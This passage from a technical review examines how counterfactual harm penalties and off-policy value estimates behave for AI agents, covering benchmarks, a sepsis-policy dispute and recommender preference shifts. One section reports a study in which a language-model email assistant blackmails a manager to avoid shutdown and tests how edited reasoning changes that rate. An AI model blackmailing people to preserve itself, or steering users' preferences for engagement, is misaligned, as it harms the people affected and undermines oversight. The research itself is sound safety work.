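Researchers usually reduce the range to a single value by assuming monotonicity, which in the hospital means that the drug never kills anyone who would have lived without it. The trial then determines the size of all four groups: 50 per cent survive either way, 10 per cent survive only with the drug, 40 per cent die either way, and nobody is harmed. Koch and Imai prove that for yes-or-no outcomes, monotonicity makes every counterfactual loss additive, so experiments can evaluate all of them.

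A trial can refute monotonicity, the assumption that the treatment harms no one, but can never confirm it. If survival fell from 50 to 40 per cent with a drug, then at least 10 per cent of all patients would have to be people who die with the drug but would have lived without it. If survival rose to 60 per cent, the drug might harm no one or might harm many. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) lists six pieces of information that could narrow the range for a causal quantity. Five are experiments. The sixth is the share of people harmed, which the paper labels an assumption because no trial can measure it. Assuming that this share is zero means assuming the answer to the question that a penalty on harm is meant to address.

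Monotonicity is easier to defend when it covers only part of the problem. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, study a system that helps people identify images by giving them a shortlist of answers. The system harms a person who would have been right alone but is wrong with the shortlist. If the shortlist omits the right answer, the person is certain to get it wrong, so monotonicity has to be assumed only when the shortlist contains the right answer. In those cases, it means that having fewer options never turns a success into a failure.

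Suppose people working alone identify 77 of 100 images correctly. The shortlist omits the right answer for 2 of those 77 and includes it for 20 of the 23 they got wrong. Under the assumption, the system harms people on exactly 2 images. Straitouri and colleagues also consider a weaker assumption that experiments can test, which is that people are on average at least as likely to succeed when a list containing the right answer is shorter. At least as many gains must then offset any hidden losses. At most 20 gains are possible, so the system harms people on between 2 and 22 images. Straitouri and colleagues report that this gap is often large in practice.

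Their method sets the length of the shortlists to keep average harm below a chosen limit. In data from studies with human participants, every system that shortened the list caused some harm, and the most accurate systems exceeded a limit of 1 per cent. The method can use people's unaided answers to estimate the harm before anyone deploys the system. The definition used by Richens and colleagues starts the comparison from what people did with the system, so someone would have to deploy it first. The two definitions measure the same thing when averaged over all cases.

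Recording more about each case can also narrow the range without assuming monotonicity. Suppose half of the hospital's patients have a gene, and the drug raises their survival from 40 to 90 per cent. In the other half, the drug lowers survival from 60 to 30 per cent, so the hospital also learns whom not to treat. The overall survival rates are still 60 per cent with the drug and 50 per cent without it. But the harm is now between 0 and 10 per cent in the first group and between 30 and 60 per cent in the second, so between 15 and 35 per cent overall.

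Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, bring a harm penalty to tasks with many decisions. At each step they subtract a multiple of the harm rate, the probability that the chosen action has a worse immediate outcome than a reference action would have had for the same person. If outcomes follow bell curves, this is

harm rate = Φ( (r₀ − r₁) / √(σ₁² + σ₀² − 2ρσ₁σ₀) )

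Here r₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the outcome under the chosen action, r₀ and σ₀ are those under the reference action, and Φ gives the probability below a point on the standard bell curve. Experiments can measure the means and standard deviations, but not ρ, the correlation between one person's two outcomes. If the action is better by 1 point on average and both standard deviations are 2, the harm rate is 36 per cent for ρ = 0 and 13 per cent for ρ = 0.9, and it falls to zero as ρ approaches 1.

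Li and colleagues recommend trying several values of ρ. With data on 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, they tried 0, 0.5 and 1, each with three penalty weights. Their policies had estimated harm rates of 6.5 to 13 per cent, compared with 26.8 per cent for a policy that ignored harm, and gave up 6 to 19 per cent of the outcome. But they report the same 26.8 per cent for every ρ, when by their own formula that figure should change with ρ, so the comparison shows little about how much the results depend on ρ. The harm rate also leaves out slow damage, because it counts only immediate outcomes.

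### Replaying an episode in a simulator

A simulator can run the same episode twice. In *Do No Harm*, Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024) record the random numbers behind each step, go back to the same state, and run a default policy, such as braking, with the same numbers. The agent is penalised only for violating a safety limit more severely than the default policy would have, so it isn't penalised for an unavoidable crash.

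They tested this with a rover on a slippery track and a lorry parking its trailer. They also tested a version that needs no replay and instead compares the two policies' average results from each state.

| Share of runs with harm | Rover | Lorry |
|---|---|---|
| Same-episode comparison, better version | 2% | 11% |
| Average comparison at each state, better version | 3% | 14% |
| Methods without either comparison | 4–10% | 16–23% |

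Replaying episodes added 5 per cent to the training time for the rover and 25 per cent for the lorry. It reduced harm only modestly more than comparing averages did, and experiments outside a simulator can measure averages.

The result of a replay also depends on how the programmer wrote the simulator. Suppose the simulator draws a random number between 0 and 1, and a jar breaks if the robot waits and the number is below 0.5. For a robot that drives past, the programmer could make the jar break when the number is below 0.5 or when it is above 0.5. Half of the jars break under either action in both versions, so no experiment could show which version is more realistic. Replays of the first version never show any harm from driving past, while in the second, every jar that breaks when the robot drives past would have survived if the robot had waited.

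*Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) shows how to separate the part of such a model that predicts the effects of actions from the part that specifies how the outcomes of different actions in the same episode are related. Experiments can typically test the first part, but the analyst has to choose the second. The choice is less arbitrary if the random numbers represent something physical, such as the friction of the road, which would be the same whether or not the rover braked.

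### Ignoring one route to the reward

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, don't try to measure harm. They pick out a part of the world that the agent shouldn't use as a means to an end, and they ignore any reward it could gain by influencing that part. They call such a part delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to damage on purpose. A person's political beliefs are one example. If Z is the delicate part, the objective is

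score(a) = E[ reward after a, with Z as it would have been under the default action ]

In the simplest test, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1. The short path earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes them. When Z is the person's position, the agent calculates its reward as though the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing them and takes the long path. If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short path. Unlike a side-effect penalty, which tries to limit changes to the world, this objective only removes the reward for causing them.

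Experiments can supply the values this objective needs for effects over a single step, but Farquhar and colleagues state that experiments generally can't do so beyond one step. Suppose a service recommends an article, which affects whether the user comes back tomorrow, and coming back shapes the user's tastes. To calculate tomorrow's reward, the designers need to know whether the user returns after the actual recommendation. To calculate how the user's tastes would have developed by default, they also need to know whether the same user would have returned after the default recommendation, but no experiment can show both outcomes.

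Carefully designed experiments can get around some of these limits. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) discusses when physical operations can produce samples of such combined outcomes. Sometimes an experimenter can feed different versions of an action to different parts of a system. For example, the robot could cut through the gap while the operator's screen shows it going round, which would separate the effect of its route from the effect of her reaction. But this doesn't help when the same user has to respond in two ways at once.

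Farquhar and colleagues therefore suggest three approximations. Designers can simulate how Z would develop under a trusted default policy, use a simple rule for how Z normally changes, or freeze Z at its present value. They concede that these estimates will sometimes be wrong, but argue that all three still remove the agent's incentive to influence Z, because the value used for Z doesn't depend on what the agent does.

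A bad estimate of Z can make the agent useless or lead it to act on a false picture of the world, but it can't make the agent gain from manipulation. If the designers wrongly assumed that the short path was clear, for example, the agent would keep trying it and get nowhere, but it would still gain nothing by pushing anyone. This is an advantage over subtracting two estimates, where an error of four per cent was enough to break the jars.

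A system with no incentive to change something can still change it, however. Farquhar and colleagues also tested their objective in a simulated recommendation service where users become more interested in whatever topics they see, with users' preferences as the delicate part. All three approximations slowed the drift in preferences compared with ordinary training, with no meaningful loss of accuracy, and simulating a default policy worked slightly better than the other two. Preferences still drifted because even random recommendations changed them somewhat, and accurate ones changed them faster by showing users the same topics more often.

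The method is safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning it is unlikely to be harmed unless something is trying to change it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that stability is hard to prove. If the delicate part is not stable, designers could penalise the shift in preferences itself, but they would need an accurate estimate of how those preferences would have developed otherwise.

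## How accurate are the estimates when they can be checked?

Researchers can check an estimate by running the target policy, usually in a simulator, and comparing the estimate with the result. As *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (2026) notes, tests against known true values normally use at least partly synthetic data. Most of these tests have no hidden confounders, so they measure how accurate the estimators are when the data can determine the policy's value.

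### Error, order and regret

Suppose the delivery robot's designers have four routines for carrying jars, and two estimators of their values.

| Routine | True value | Estimator X | Estimator Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 30 | 18 |
| 2 | 18 | 29 | 19 |
| 3 | 15 | 28 | 15 |
| 4 | 10 | 27 | 10 |

Absolute error is the average distance between the estimates and the true values. It is 12.75 for X and 0.75 for Y. Rank correlation compares only the order. It is 1 if the estimates put the policies in the right order, about 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if the order is reversed. X scores 1 and Y scores 0.8. Regret is the value lost by running the policy with the highest estimate instead of the best one. It is 0 for X, which puts the best routine first even though all its estimates are far from the true values, and 2 for Y, which puts the second-best routine first. Regret@5 is less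 strict, because the tester can run the five policies with the highest estimates and keep the best.

Designers choosing between finished policies need to know only how the policies rank. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds that they may still want a policy's absolute value before deploying it, to judge how costly or dangerous it could be. *Beyond IPS* (2026), which tests estimators for advertising systems, reports three separate measures: regret, the share of correct choices, and the percentage error in the values.

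A penalty with a fixed λ needs accurate gaps between values as well as the right order, because it subtracts a difference between two values from the task reward. The true gaps between the best routine and the others are 2, 5 and 10, but X estimates them as 1, 2 and 3. Raising λ can't correct all three, because they would have to grow by different factors (2, 2.5 and 3.3). An estimator that added 10 to every value would get every gap right despite an absolute error of 10.

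The main benchmarks don't score the gap between two value estimates. Absolute error does limit how wrong that gap can be, since if each estimate is within e of the truth, the gap is off by at most 2e. Even a perfect rank correlation doesn't limit the gap's error. The benchmarks also score a policy's average value over many starting states, while a penalty requires a comparison within a single state.

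### Thirty-three methods in eight environments

Voloshin, Le and colleagues ran the first broad comparison in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They tested 33 methods in eight environments, from small graphs with a handful of decisions to the Atari racing game Enduro with 1,000 decisions. They found each target policy's true value by running it 10,000 times, and repeated every experiment with ten sets of records.

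In experiments by Voloshin and colleagues, no method was consistently the best. The most dependable one combined fitted Q evaluation (FQE) with a doubly robust correction applied to only part of each trajectory. It came within 10 per cent of the best result in 30 per cent of the experimental conditions. FQE alone did so in 24 per cent, and the best form of importance sampling in 5 per cent. The doubly robust methods did much better than the direct ones when the researchers deliberately left information out of the state, but often did worse when the environment was random or the behaviour policy was unknown.

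The study also tested whether a long horizon is the main source of error, as many researchers believed. It took the largest ratio between the two policies' action probabilities and raised it to the power of the number of steps. The result grows when the task gets longer or when the policies differ more at each step. Starting from a short task and similar policies, the study increased this quantity by the same amount in each way. Lengthening the task increased squared error about 10-fold, and making the policies more different increased it about 100-fold. Typical errors therefore grew roughly 3-fold and 10-fold.

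This was only one set-up, but it matters for penalties because a stepwise baseline shortens the period of inaction without reducing the mismatch between accepting and refusing corrections.

In Enduro, none of the direct methods convincingly beat the naive guess that a policy will earn the average reward in the records. Voloshin and colleagues conclude that all the estimators fail in the hardest environments, although they say that much more data might help.

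### Policies that stay close to the data

Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether FQE can choose between policies learned from records. For each of several simulated control tasks, they trained 256 policies with three learning methods and different settings, then ran every policy for 100 episodes to find its actual value.

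One learning method copied the recorded actions, and another copied them with a preference for those that seemed to work well. For most tasks, FQE ranked the policies from each of these methods with a correlation above 0.9. The third method, D4PG, could choose whichever action its own value estimates rated highest. On tasks that involved controlling a humanoid body from camera images, FQE ranked D4PG's policies poorly and greatly overestimated their values. D4PG's own estimates from training were even less accurate, and in extreme cases they rated its policies as the best of all when they were the worst.

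So the high correlations apply to policies that resemble the recorded behaviour, which the policies in a safety penalty generally don't.

*Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021) tested this difference more systematically, with between 10 and 96 policies per task, each run at least 1,000 times. In the easier half of the benchmark, the records come from agents in training, which tried a wide range of actions, and the target policies were learned from those same records. In the harder half, the records come from sources such as human demonstrations or random movement, and the target policies were learned separately. The paper reports a rank correlation of 0.69 for the easier half and 0.25 for the harder one. No method came close to perfect on any of the three measures.

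The best method also depended on the measure. In the harder half, FQE had the lowest absolute error and regret, but importance sampling and the doubly robust method ranked the policies better. When a simulated four-legged robot had to find its way through a maze, no method had a low absolute error, and only importance sampling had a rank correlation consistently above zero.

Fu and colleagues describe two kinds of error on the easier tasks. FQE, when it did badly, severely overestimated the values of poor policies, while a learned model that did badly gave all the policies similar values. Either error would tend to make a safety penalty too small. If the robot has broken the jars, its prospects on the jar job are poor, and overrating those prospects hides the damage. Giving all policies similar values would put the penalty near zero whatever the robot did.

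Zhang and colleagues tested their learned models on the easier half of the same benchmark. These are some of the results for a task in which a simulated cheetah has to run:

| Estimator | Rank correlation | Regret@5 (normalised) | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | −0.01 | 0.40 | 44.3 |
| FQE | 0.67 | 0.11 | 36.5 |
| Model that predicts features separately | 0.64 | 0.24 | 13.6 |
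| Model that predicts features in sequence | 0.74 | 0.01 | 4.6 |

The rewards in this task are at most 1 per step and the discount factor is 0.995, so no policy can be worth more than 200. FQE and the model that predicts features separately rank the policies about equally well. FQE's errors are 2.7 times as large, but its regret is lower. The model that predicts features in sequence is accurate to within about 2 per cent of the maximum value. However, its error was 21 on a humanoid running task, where its rank correlation was 0.90, and its rank correlation was negative on a ball-insertion task.

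### Estimates in 2026

*Prior-Data Fitted Networks for In-Context Off-Policy Evaluation* (Yu, Li and Zhou, 2026) presents a neural network trained on thousands of invented decision problems with known answers. Given the target policy and a summary of a few records from a new problem, the network estimates the policy's value without further training.

The method was tested in four small environments: moving around a grid, treating tumours, dispatching vehicles, and treating sepsis in a simulator built from hospital data. Each dataset had between 4 and 160 trajectories. A separate network was trained for each environment, and its absolute error was 20 to 67 per cent lower than that of the best of six existing methods. The last column comes from another experiment, in which the networks were retrained without any information from the records.

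| World | Error of best existing method | Error of pretrained network | Increase in network's error without records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.953 | 0.765 | 3% |
| Tumour treatment | 1.229 | 0.682 | 67% |
| Vehicle dispatch | 0.566 | 0.318 | 226% |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.199 | 0.065 | 30% |

In the grid world, the records hardly mattered. The network did well mainly because it had learned what policies like the target policy are usually worth in similar grids. Relying on what is typical is a sensible way to reduce the average error when data are scarce, but a safety penalty also has to work in unusual cases. If driving through the gap is harmless in nearly all the practice workshops, the network will tend to underestimate the damage in the workshop with the jars.

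The method's accuracy depends heavily on the choice of practice problems. When Yu and colleagues replaced the rewards in these problems with random ones, the error for tumour treatment rose from 0.66 to 3.83. The method also works only in environments small enough to list every state and action.

The older methods still vary widely in accuracy. FQE, which did well in the earlier benchmarks, had an average error of 13.2 in the dispatch world, compared with 0.57 for self-normalised importance sampling. Each dataset there had at most 24 trajectories.

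For agents built on language models, the values can be several times too high. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) uses a learned simulator of the agent's surroundings to estimate how often the agent will succeed. The paper compares the estimates with the true success rates under five conditions in each of several tests. Two of the tests, with the paper's labels, show why a good ranking isn't enough:

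| | HP-DPO | ALF-iter3 |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate, highest and lowest | 0.165 and 0.065 | 0.250 and 0.000 |
| Estimates for the same two conditions | 0.508 and 0.364 | 0.792 and 0.778 |
| True gap | 0.100 | 0.250 |
| Estimated gap | 0.144 | 0.014 |
| Rank correlation over all five conditions | 0.90 | 0.87 |

The rank correlations, calculated here from the published averages, are almost the same. But a penalty based on the gap would be 44 per cent too large in HP-DPO and about 94 per cent too small in ALF-iter3. If designers chose λ to give the right penalty in HP-DPO, the penalty in ALF-iter3 would be about 26 times too small. In one ALF-iter3 condition, the estimated success rate is 78 per cent, but the agent never succeeded.

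One way to look for such errors without running the policy is to test how well the simulator predicts records it wasn't trained on. Zhang and colleagues found that models that predicted these records very well generally gave accurate values, but that for weaker models, prediction accuracy was little guide to the accuracy of the values. For the language-model agents in the 2026 paper, there was no consistent relationship between prediction accuracy and the accuracy of the values.

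### A treatment policy that nobody ran

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but they disagree about the doses. In 2018 Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician, a policy learned from intensive-care records. According to *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), it groups patients into 750 states and, every four hours, chooses one of 25 treatments based on the patient's state. Its reward depends on whether the patient is alive after 90 days.

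Komorowski and colleagues used self-normalised importance sampling to estimate this policy's value, and their estimate was higher than the value of the doctors' own policy. Nobody treated patients with the policy to measure its value directly.

Jeter and colleagues then applied the same kind of estimator to a policy of never giving either treatment. In most of their repetitions, this policy scored higher than the doctors, even though withholding both treatments from patients with severe sepsis would be disastrous.

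Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that when the estimator evaluates the policy of no treatment, it discards patients who received any drug, which leaves only the healthiest. For example, suppose a hospital has 500 mildly ill patients, of whom 95 per cent survive with or without drugs, and 500 severely ill patients, of whom 65 per cent survive with drugs and 20 per cent would survive without them. Doctors leave 80 per cent of the mildly ill untreated, but only one in a thousand of the severely ill.

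| | Survival |
|---|---|
| Doctors' policy | 80% |
| No treatment, true value | 57.5% |
| No treatment, estimate if the records contain no untreated severe case | 95% |

About 61 per cent of datasets of this size would contain no untreated severe case, and the estimate would then be the survival rate of the untreated mild cases. If there is one untreated severe case, it has a weight of 1,000, twice the total weight of the 400 untreated mild cases, so the estimate is 98 per cent if that patient lived and 32 per cent if they died. The estimate varies this much even without a hidden confounder, since severity is recorded and the weights are correct.

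There may well be confounders too. *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* raises this problem for policies of no treatment, noting that doctors occasionally withhold treatment from critically ill patients because the family has decided to stop extraordinary measures. The outcomes of such patients reveal little about what would happen to anyone else without treatment.

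Komorowski and colleagues argued that their policy, the AI Clinician, couldn't be benefiting from this bias, because it gives more vasopressors than the doctors did. If the bias were strong, they said, the policy would mostly recommend no treatment. They also objected that Jeter and colleagues had used a different model and only 5,366 patients. These are fair reasons not to treat the critique as a refutation of the AI Clinician, but they don't show that its score was right. A policy that gives more drugs can also get a misleading score if the few patients whose treatment matched it were unusual.

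Not many patients can have received the recommended treatment at every step. Doctors had chosen it more than 5 per cent of the time in 513 of the 750 states, and no more than 5 per cent of the time in the other 237. Komorowski and colleagues present the first figure as evidence that the policy avoids rare decisions. But a patient's record contains about 14 decisions, so even if doctors had followed the recommendation half the time, only about one patient in 16,000 would have received the recommended treatment throughout.

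The reply also reports a check on the model of how patients' conditions change. In 2.5 million simulated cases, the model predicted a death rate of 22.47 per cent, and the actual rate was 22.5 per cent. But the simulated patients were treated under the same doctors' policy that produced the records. A model that passes this check can still be badly wrong about treatments that doctors rarely gave.

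*How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) reports a related argument from 2019 that Q-learning may recommend a dangerous treatment for severely ill patients, because the usual treatments have consistently poor results in these patients while rare ones can have high but noisy estimates.

Komorowski and colleagues always described the AI Clinician as a proof of concept that needed testing on new patients before clinical use. Its successor again relied on off-policy estimates. *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020) limits each patient's weight to between 10⁻³⁰ and 10¹⁰, a range so wide that one patient could still outweigh all the others. The cardiovascular paper cites earlier researchers who argued that every off-policy method is unreliable for sepsis and that even the best may not distinguish obviously good policies from obviously bad ones.

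### Edited thoughts and resampled thoughts

An experimenter can return to any point in a language-model agent's written reasoning, change the text and let the agent continue, which isn't possible with patients. This looks like a direct way to find out what the agent would have done if, for example, it had hesitated before resisting a shutdown.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) show that the answer depends on where the added text comes from. In one scenario, an AI email assistant learns that a manager will shut it down and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. The researchers added sentences to the model's reasoning that expressed doubt, ethical concerns or other reasons to hold back. Some were handwritten, some came from other models, and some from the same model in a different context. For comparison, the researchers had the model write many possible next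 sentences at the same point and kept those with the intended meaning.

The inserted sentences barely changed the rate of blackmail. The resampled sentences had much larger effects, and some types eliminated blackmail. A second scenario, about whistleblowing, showed the same pattern. The wording must matter, because a language model's next words depend only on the text so far, so a hidden confounder can't explain the difference. Macar and colleagues observe that the models often ignored the inserted sentences or quickly overrode them.

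The experiment has no independent true value to check the estimates against, so it doesn't show that one method is accurate and the other isn't. Inserting a sentence measures how the agent reacts to text it probably wouldn't have written, while resampling measures what follows when the agent reaches the thought by itself. Estimating what a more hesitant agent would do requires the resampling result, which is available only if the model sometimes produces the thought. If an agent never considers refusing a correction, the experimenter has no such samples to select.

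Removing a thought is also difficult, because the model may restate it a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled repeatedly until the idea no longer reappeared. When they removed sentences only once, all types of sentence seemed about equally important to the decision to blackmail. After the more thorough removal, planning sentences had larger effects, and sentences about self-preservation had almost none.

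## What happens when an agent is trained against an estimated penalty?

Most of the tests so far compared an estimate with the true value of a finished policy, so an error affected only the reported result. In training, the estimate affects which policy the agent adopts next, and an agent that searches for low penalties will tend to find actions whose estimated penalties are too low.

### The lowest of ten estimates

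Suppose the delivery robot has ten routes through the gap, and each breaks enough jars to deserve a penalty of 1.5. The estimated penalties have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.7. Each estimate is right on average, but the robot takes the route with the lowest one. The lowest of ten such estimates is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the true penalty, which puts it at about 0.4 instead of 1.5.

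At λ = 1, the robot cuts through if any estimate is below 1, because cutting through then scores more than the 9 for going round. This happened in about 24 per cent of datasets with one route and happens in 93 per cent with ten, although no route is more dangerous and no estimate is less accurate.

Errors are usually largest where data are thin, so selection also pushes the agent towards options it has little data on. If the robot has plenty of data on nine of the routes, the errors in their estimates might have a standard deviation of only 0.1, while the tenth route's stays at 0.7. The nine estimates then practically never fall below 1, but the tenth does in about 24 per cent of datasets, and the robot cuts through by that route.

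If the robot underestimates how much a delivery route reduces the value of the jar job, taking the route won't necessarily correct the mistake, because it delivers the parcel as expected and never carries a jar. It may see the broken glass, but it has to do the jar job now and then to learn how much the glass has reduced that job's value. Overestimating how good the route is for delivering parcels is easier to correct, since the robot gets less reward than it expected and lowers its estimate.

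Paine and colleagues' experiment isolates the effect of selection because its three learning methods updated their value estimates by the same rule and differed only in how they chose actions. The more freely a method could choose actions based on its own estimates, the more those estimates overestimated the value of its policies. Re-estimating the values with the policies held fixed reduced this overestimation considerably.

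Selection biases cost estimates in the opposite direction, making them too low. In constrained reinforcement learning, an agent maximises its reward while keeping a separate total, the cost, below a limit. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared the costs that two such methods estimated during training with the average cost over 1,000 episodes of the same policy. The estimates were consistently too low in several environments. These agents were running the policies they evaluated, so they had much better data than an agent has about a policy it never runs. When the researchers raised the estimates in states that resembled earlier unsafe ones, the bias shrank to nearly zero and the agents broke their limits less.

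*Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) explains why such errors matter more for costs than for rewards. A reward estimate can be far off and still be useful if it ranks the actions correctly, but a cost estimate that is too low can make an unsafe policy appear within the limit.

### A penalty for harmless actions

In a penalty built from absolute differences, noise also makes harmless actions look harmful, and attainable utility preservation (AUP) adds up this excess over many auxiliary rewards. If an action changes nothing, the two Q-values for each auxiliary reward are really equal. If each estimate has an independent bell-curve error with standard deviation σ, the difference between them has a standard deviation of √2 × σ, and its average size is

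E|difference| = √2 × σ × √(2/π) ≈ 1.13σ

With 30 auxiliary rewards, as in Turner and colleagues' grid worlds, an action with no effect therefore gets an expected penalty of about 34σ. The penalty for doing nothing is still exactly zero.

Suppose the 30 Q-values are all 20 and σ is 0.7, or 3.5 per cent of each value. The penalty for a harmless step is then about 24. Dividing by the scale of 600 gives 0.04, so at the default λ of 0.67 each step reduces the agent's reward by about 0.026. Reaching the goal in those worlds yielded only 0.33 after the penalty, so 13 harmless steps would cancel that gain.

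The noise also hides real damage. If another action lowers all 30 values by σ, its true penalty is 30σ, compared with zero for the harmless action. Their expected estimates are 42σ and 34σ, a difference of only 8σ.

Whether noise makes an agent too timid or too bold depends partly on the number of auxiliary rewards. With 30 independent ones, the penalty for a harmless action varies by only about 14 per cent around its average, so nearly every action receives a substantial penalty and the agent tends to do nothing. With a single auxiliary reward, as in SafeLife, the penalty varies by 76 per cent, so some actions receive almost no penalty by chance and the agent can select them. This may also happen when one network estimates all 30 values, because its errors could be correlated. The average penalty would still be 34σ, but its relative variation could be as large as with a single reward.

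### Errors that both values share

The two Q-values in each difference start from the same state and often come from the same network, so their errors are probably correlated. If the correlation is ρ, the expected penalty for a harmless action becomes 34σ × √(1 − ρ). This is 11σ for ρ = 0.9 and 3.4σ for ρ = 0.99, so the excess disappears only when the errors are nearly identical.

The errors in the two value estimates are probably most alike when an action hardly matters, because the agent then faces almost the same future whether or not it takes the action. Breaking jars leads to states that the network has learned less well, so less of the error cancels when one estimate is subtracted from the other.

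However, equal estimates don't imply equal errors. A network that ignores the jars might value the jar job at 19.25 both after waiting and after cutting through. The estimated penalty is then zero, but the errors are −0.75 and +0.75. Opposite errors are the worst case for a subtraction because their sizes add.

In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) train models that take what happened and predict what another action would have changed under the same randomness. If a customer takes a jar by chance, the jar is missing from both outcomes, so it doesn't affect the difference between them. They prove conditions under which such comparisons reduce the variance of training updates without adding bias. Because AUP compares averages, how a model pairs the outcomes of two actions affects only the noise in the estimate.

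### Values that grow without limit

Auxiliary Q-functions usually combine three features that can make learning unstable. The agent updates each estimate towards another estimate (bootstrapping). It learns from behaviour intended for a different task. In a large world, it also estimates values with a neural network, so updating the estimate for one state changes the estimates for others.

The earlier example of the door and the bench had all three features, and the estimated values grew by 8 per cent a round even though there was no reward. Removing any one of the features stops the growth. If each place has its own table entry, both values shrink to zero. If the robot learns from the total rewards it collected, its estimates reach zero immediately. If its data comes from the policy it is evaluating, the values also shrink.

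In that example, the bench's estimated value is always twice the door's. A penalty based on the difference would therefore grow without limit, and the robot would stop moving between them even though neither has any value for the auxiliary goal.

Some methods for stabilising training also damage the estimates. The DICE methods, which weight records by state and action, learn better policies in large worlds if each update treats the estimate for the next state as fixed, a shortcut called a semi-gradient. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that the resulting weights still correct for the policy's choice of actions, but not for how often it visits each state. The policies still earn high rewards, but cost estimates based on these weights are invalid, and an agent that relied on them failed to keep its cost below the limit.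 Recovering the missing state weights reduced the typical error in estimated values 3- to 12-fold on three simulated robots.

Training an agent to be robust can also make its Q-values less accurate for actions it doesn't take. Adversarial training teaches an agent to keep choosing the same action when someone slightly alters its input, such as by changing a few pixels of an image. It does this partly by raising the estimated value of the best action well above the others, whether or not the others stay in the right order. Korkmaz (2026) proves in the supplementary material of *How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning* that wrong Q-values can therefore score better on the training objective than the correct ones. For example, if three actions are really worth 1, 0.5 and 0.45, estimates of 1.1, 0.45 and 0.495 can score better, even though they overrate the best action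 and reverse the order of the other two.

Korkmaz also made trained agents take the actions they rated second best or worst. In the video game RoadRunner, taking the second-best action hurt an adversarially trained agent's performance far more than an ordinary agent's, while taking the worst-rated action hurt it less. The ordinary agent therefore had better estimates of the alternatives. This matters for AUP, which relies on the Q-value of doing nothing even when the agent never does it, because an agent can choose its actions well and still estimate that value poorly.

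### Penalising shifts in users' preferences

A recommendation service that maximises long-term engagement has an incentive to change users' tastes, because some are easier to satisfy than others. Farquhar and colleagues addressed this by not counting any reward gained through such changes. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, penalised the changes themselves. This requires estimating how a user's preferences would have developed otherwise, and their comparison was a service that recommends items at random.

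Nobody can observe real users' preferences directly, so the researchers simulated users. Each user's taste is a direction on a circle, initially near 130 degrees. Users tend to choose items that match their taste, and their taste gradually moves towards what they expect the service to offer. Their choices are more predictable when their taste is near 80 or 270 degrees, so the service can get more engagement by steering them there.

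The researchers recorded 10,000 simulated trajectories of ten steps each under a mixture of recommendation policies. They trained a neural network on 7,500 of these and tested it on the rest. The network had to infer users' preferences from data that contained only what the service offered and what users chose. They gave it the formula by which preferences produce choices, but not the rules by which preferences change. It predicted preferences about as well as a calculation that used the true rules.

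The score has three parts. Engagement measures how well the chosen items match the user's current preferences. The other two parts measure how well the same items would have matched the user's initial preferences, and the preferences the user would have developed with random recommendations. An unpenalised agent maximised engagement alone, and a penalised agent maximised the sum. Both first trained on the true simulated users. The researchers then calculated their scores from the true preferences and from the network's estimates:

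| Part of the score | Unpenalised, true | Unpenalised, estimated | Penalised, true | Penalised, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 7.49 | 5.58 | 5.28 | 5.42 |
| Initial preferences | −0.08 | 1.28 | 6.21 | 5.57 |
| Preferences after random recommendations | −1.09 | 2.05 | 4.57 | 3.88 |
| Sum | 6.33 | 8.91 | 16.05 | 14.87 |

The estimates ranked the two agents correctly, but they put the gap between them at 5.96 when it was really 9.72. If the unpenalised agent had some other advantage worth 7 points, a company relying on the estimates would wrongly choose it.

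The error is larger for the shift itself, which Carroll and colleagues measure as engagement under current preferences minus engagement under the comparison preferences. Relative to random recommendations, the unpenalised agent's true shift was 7.49 + 1.09 = 8.58, but the estimate was 5.58 − 2.05 = 3.53. The penalised agent's true shift was 0.71, and the estimate was 1.54. The network therefore underestimated the harmful shift by more than half and gave about twice the true value for the small one. One plausible reason is that the unpenalised agent drove users to extremes that were rare in the records.

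The researchers also trained both agents inside the learned model, as a company might have to do if experimenting on real users were too risky. The unpenalised agent's true score was 3.36, less than half the estimate of 7.17. The penalised agent's true score was 15.52, only 0.53 below that of the agent trained on true users. It was also slightly above the estimate of 15.15, so the agent evidently hadn't found large errors in the model to exploit.

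This is good evidence that training against an estimated counterfactual penalty can work. But the agent could choose from only six mixes of content, which left it few ways to exploit errors. The learned model also had the correct formula for users' choices, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences may change in more complicated ways.

### How often do agents exceed an estimated limit?

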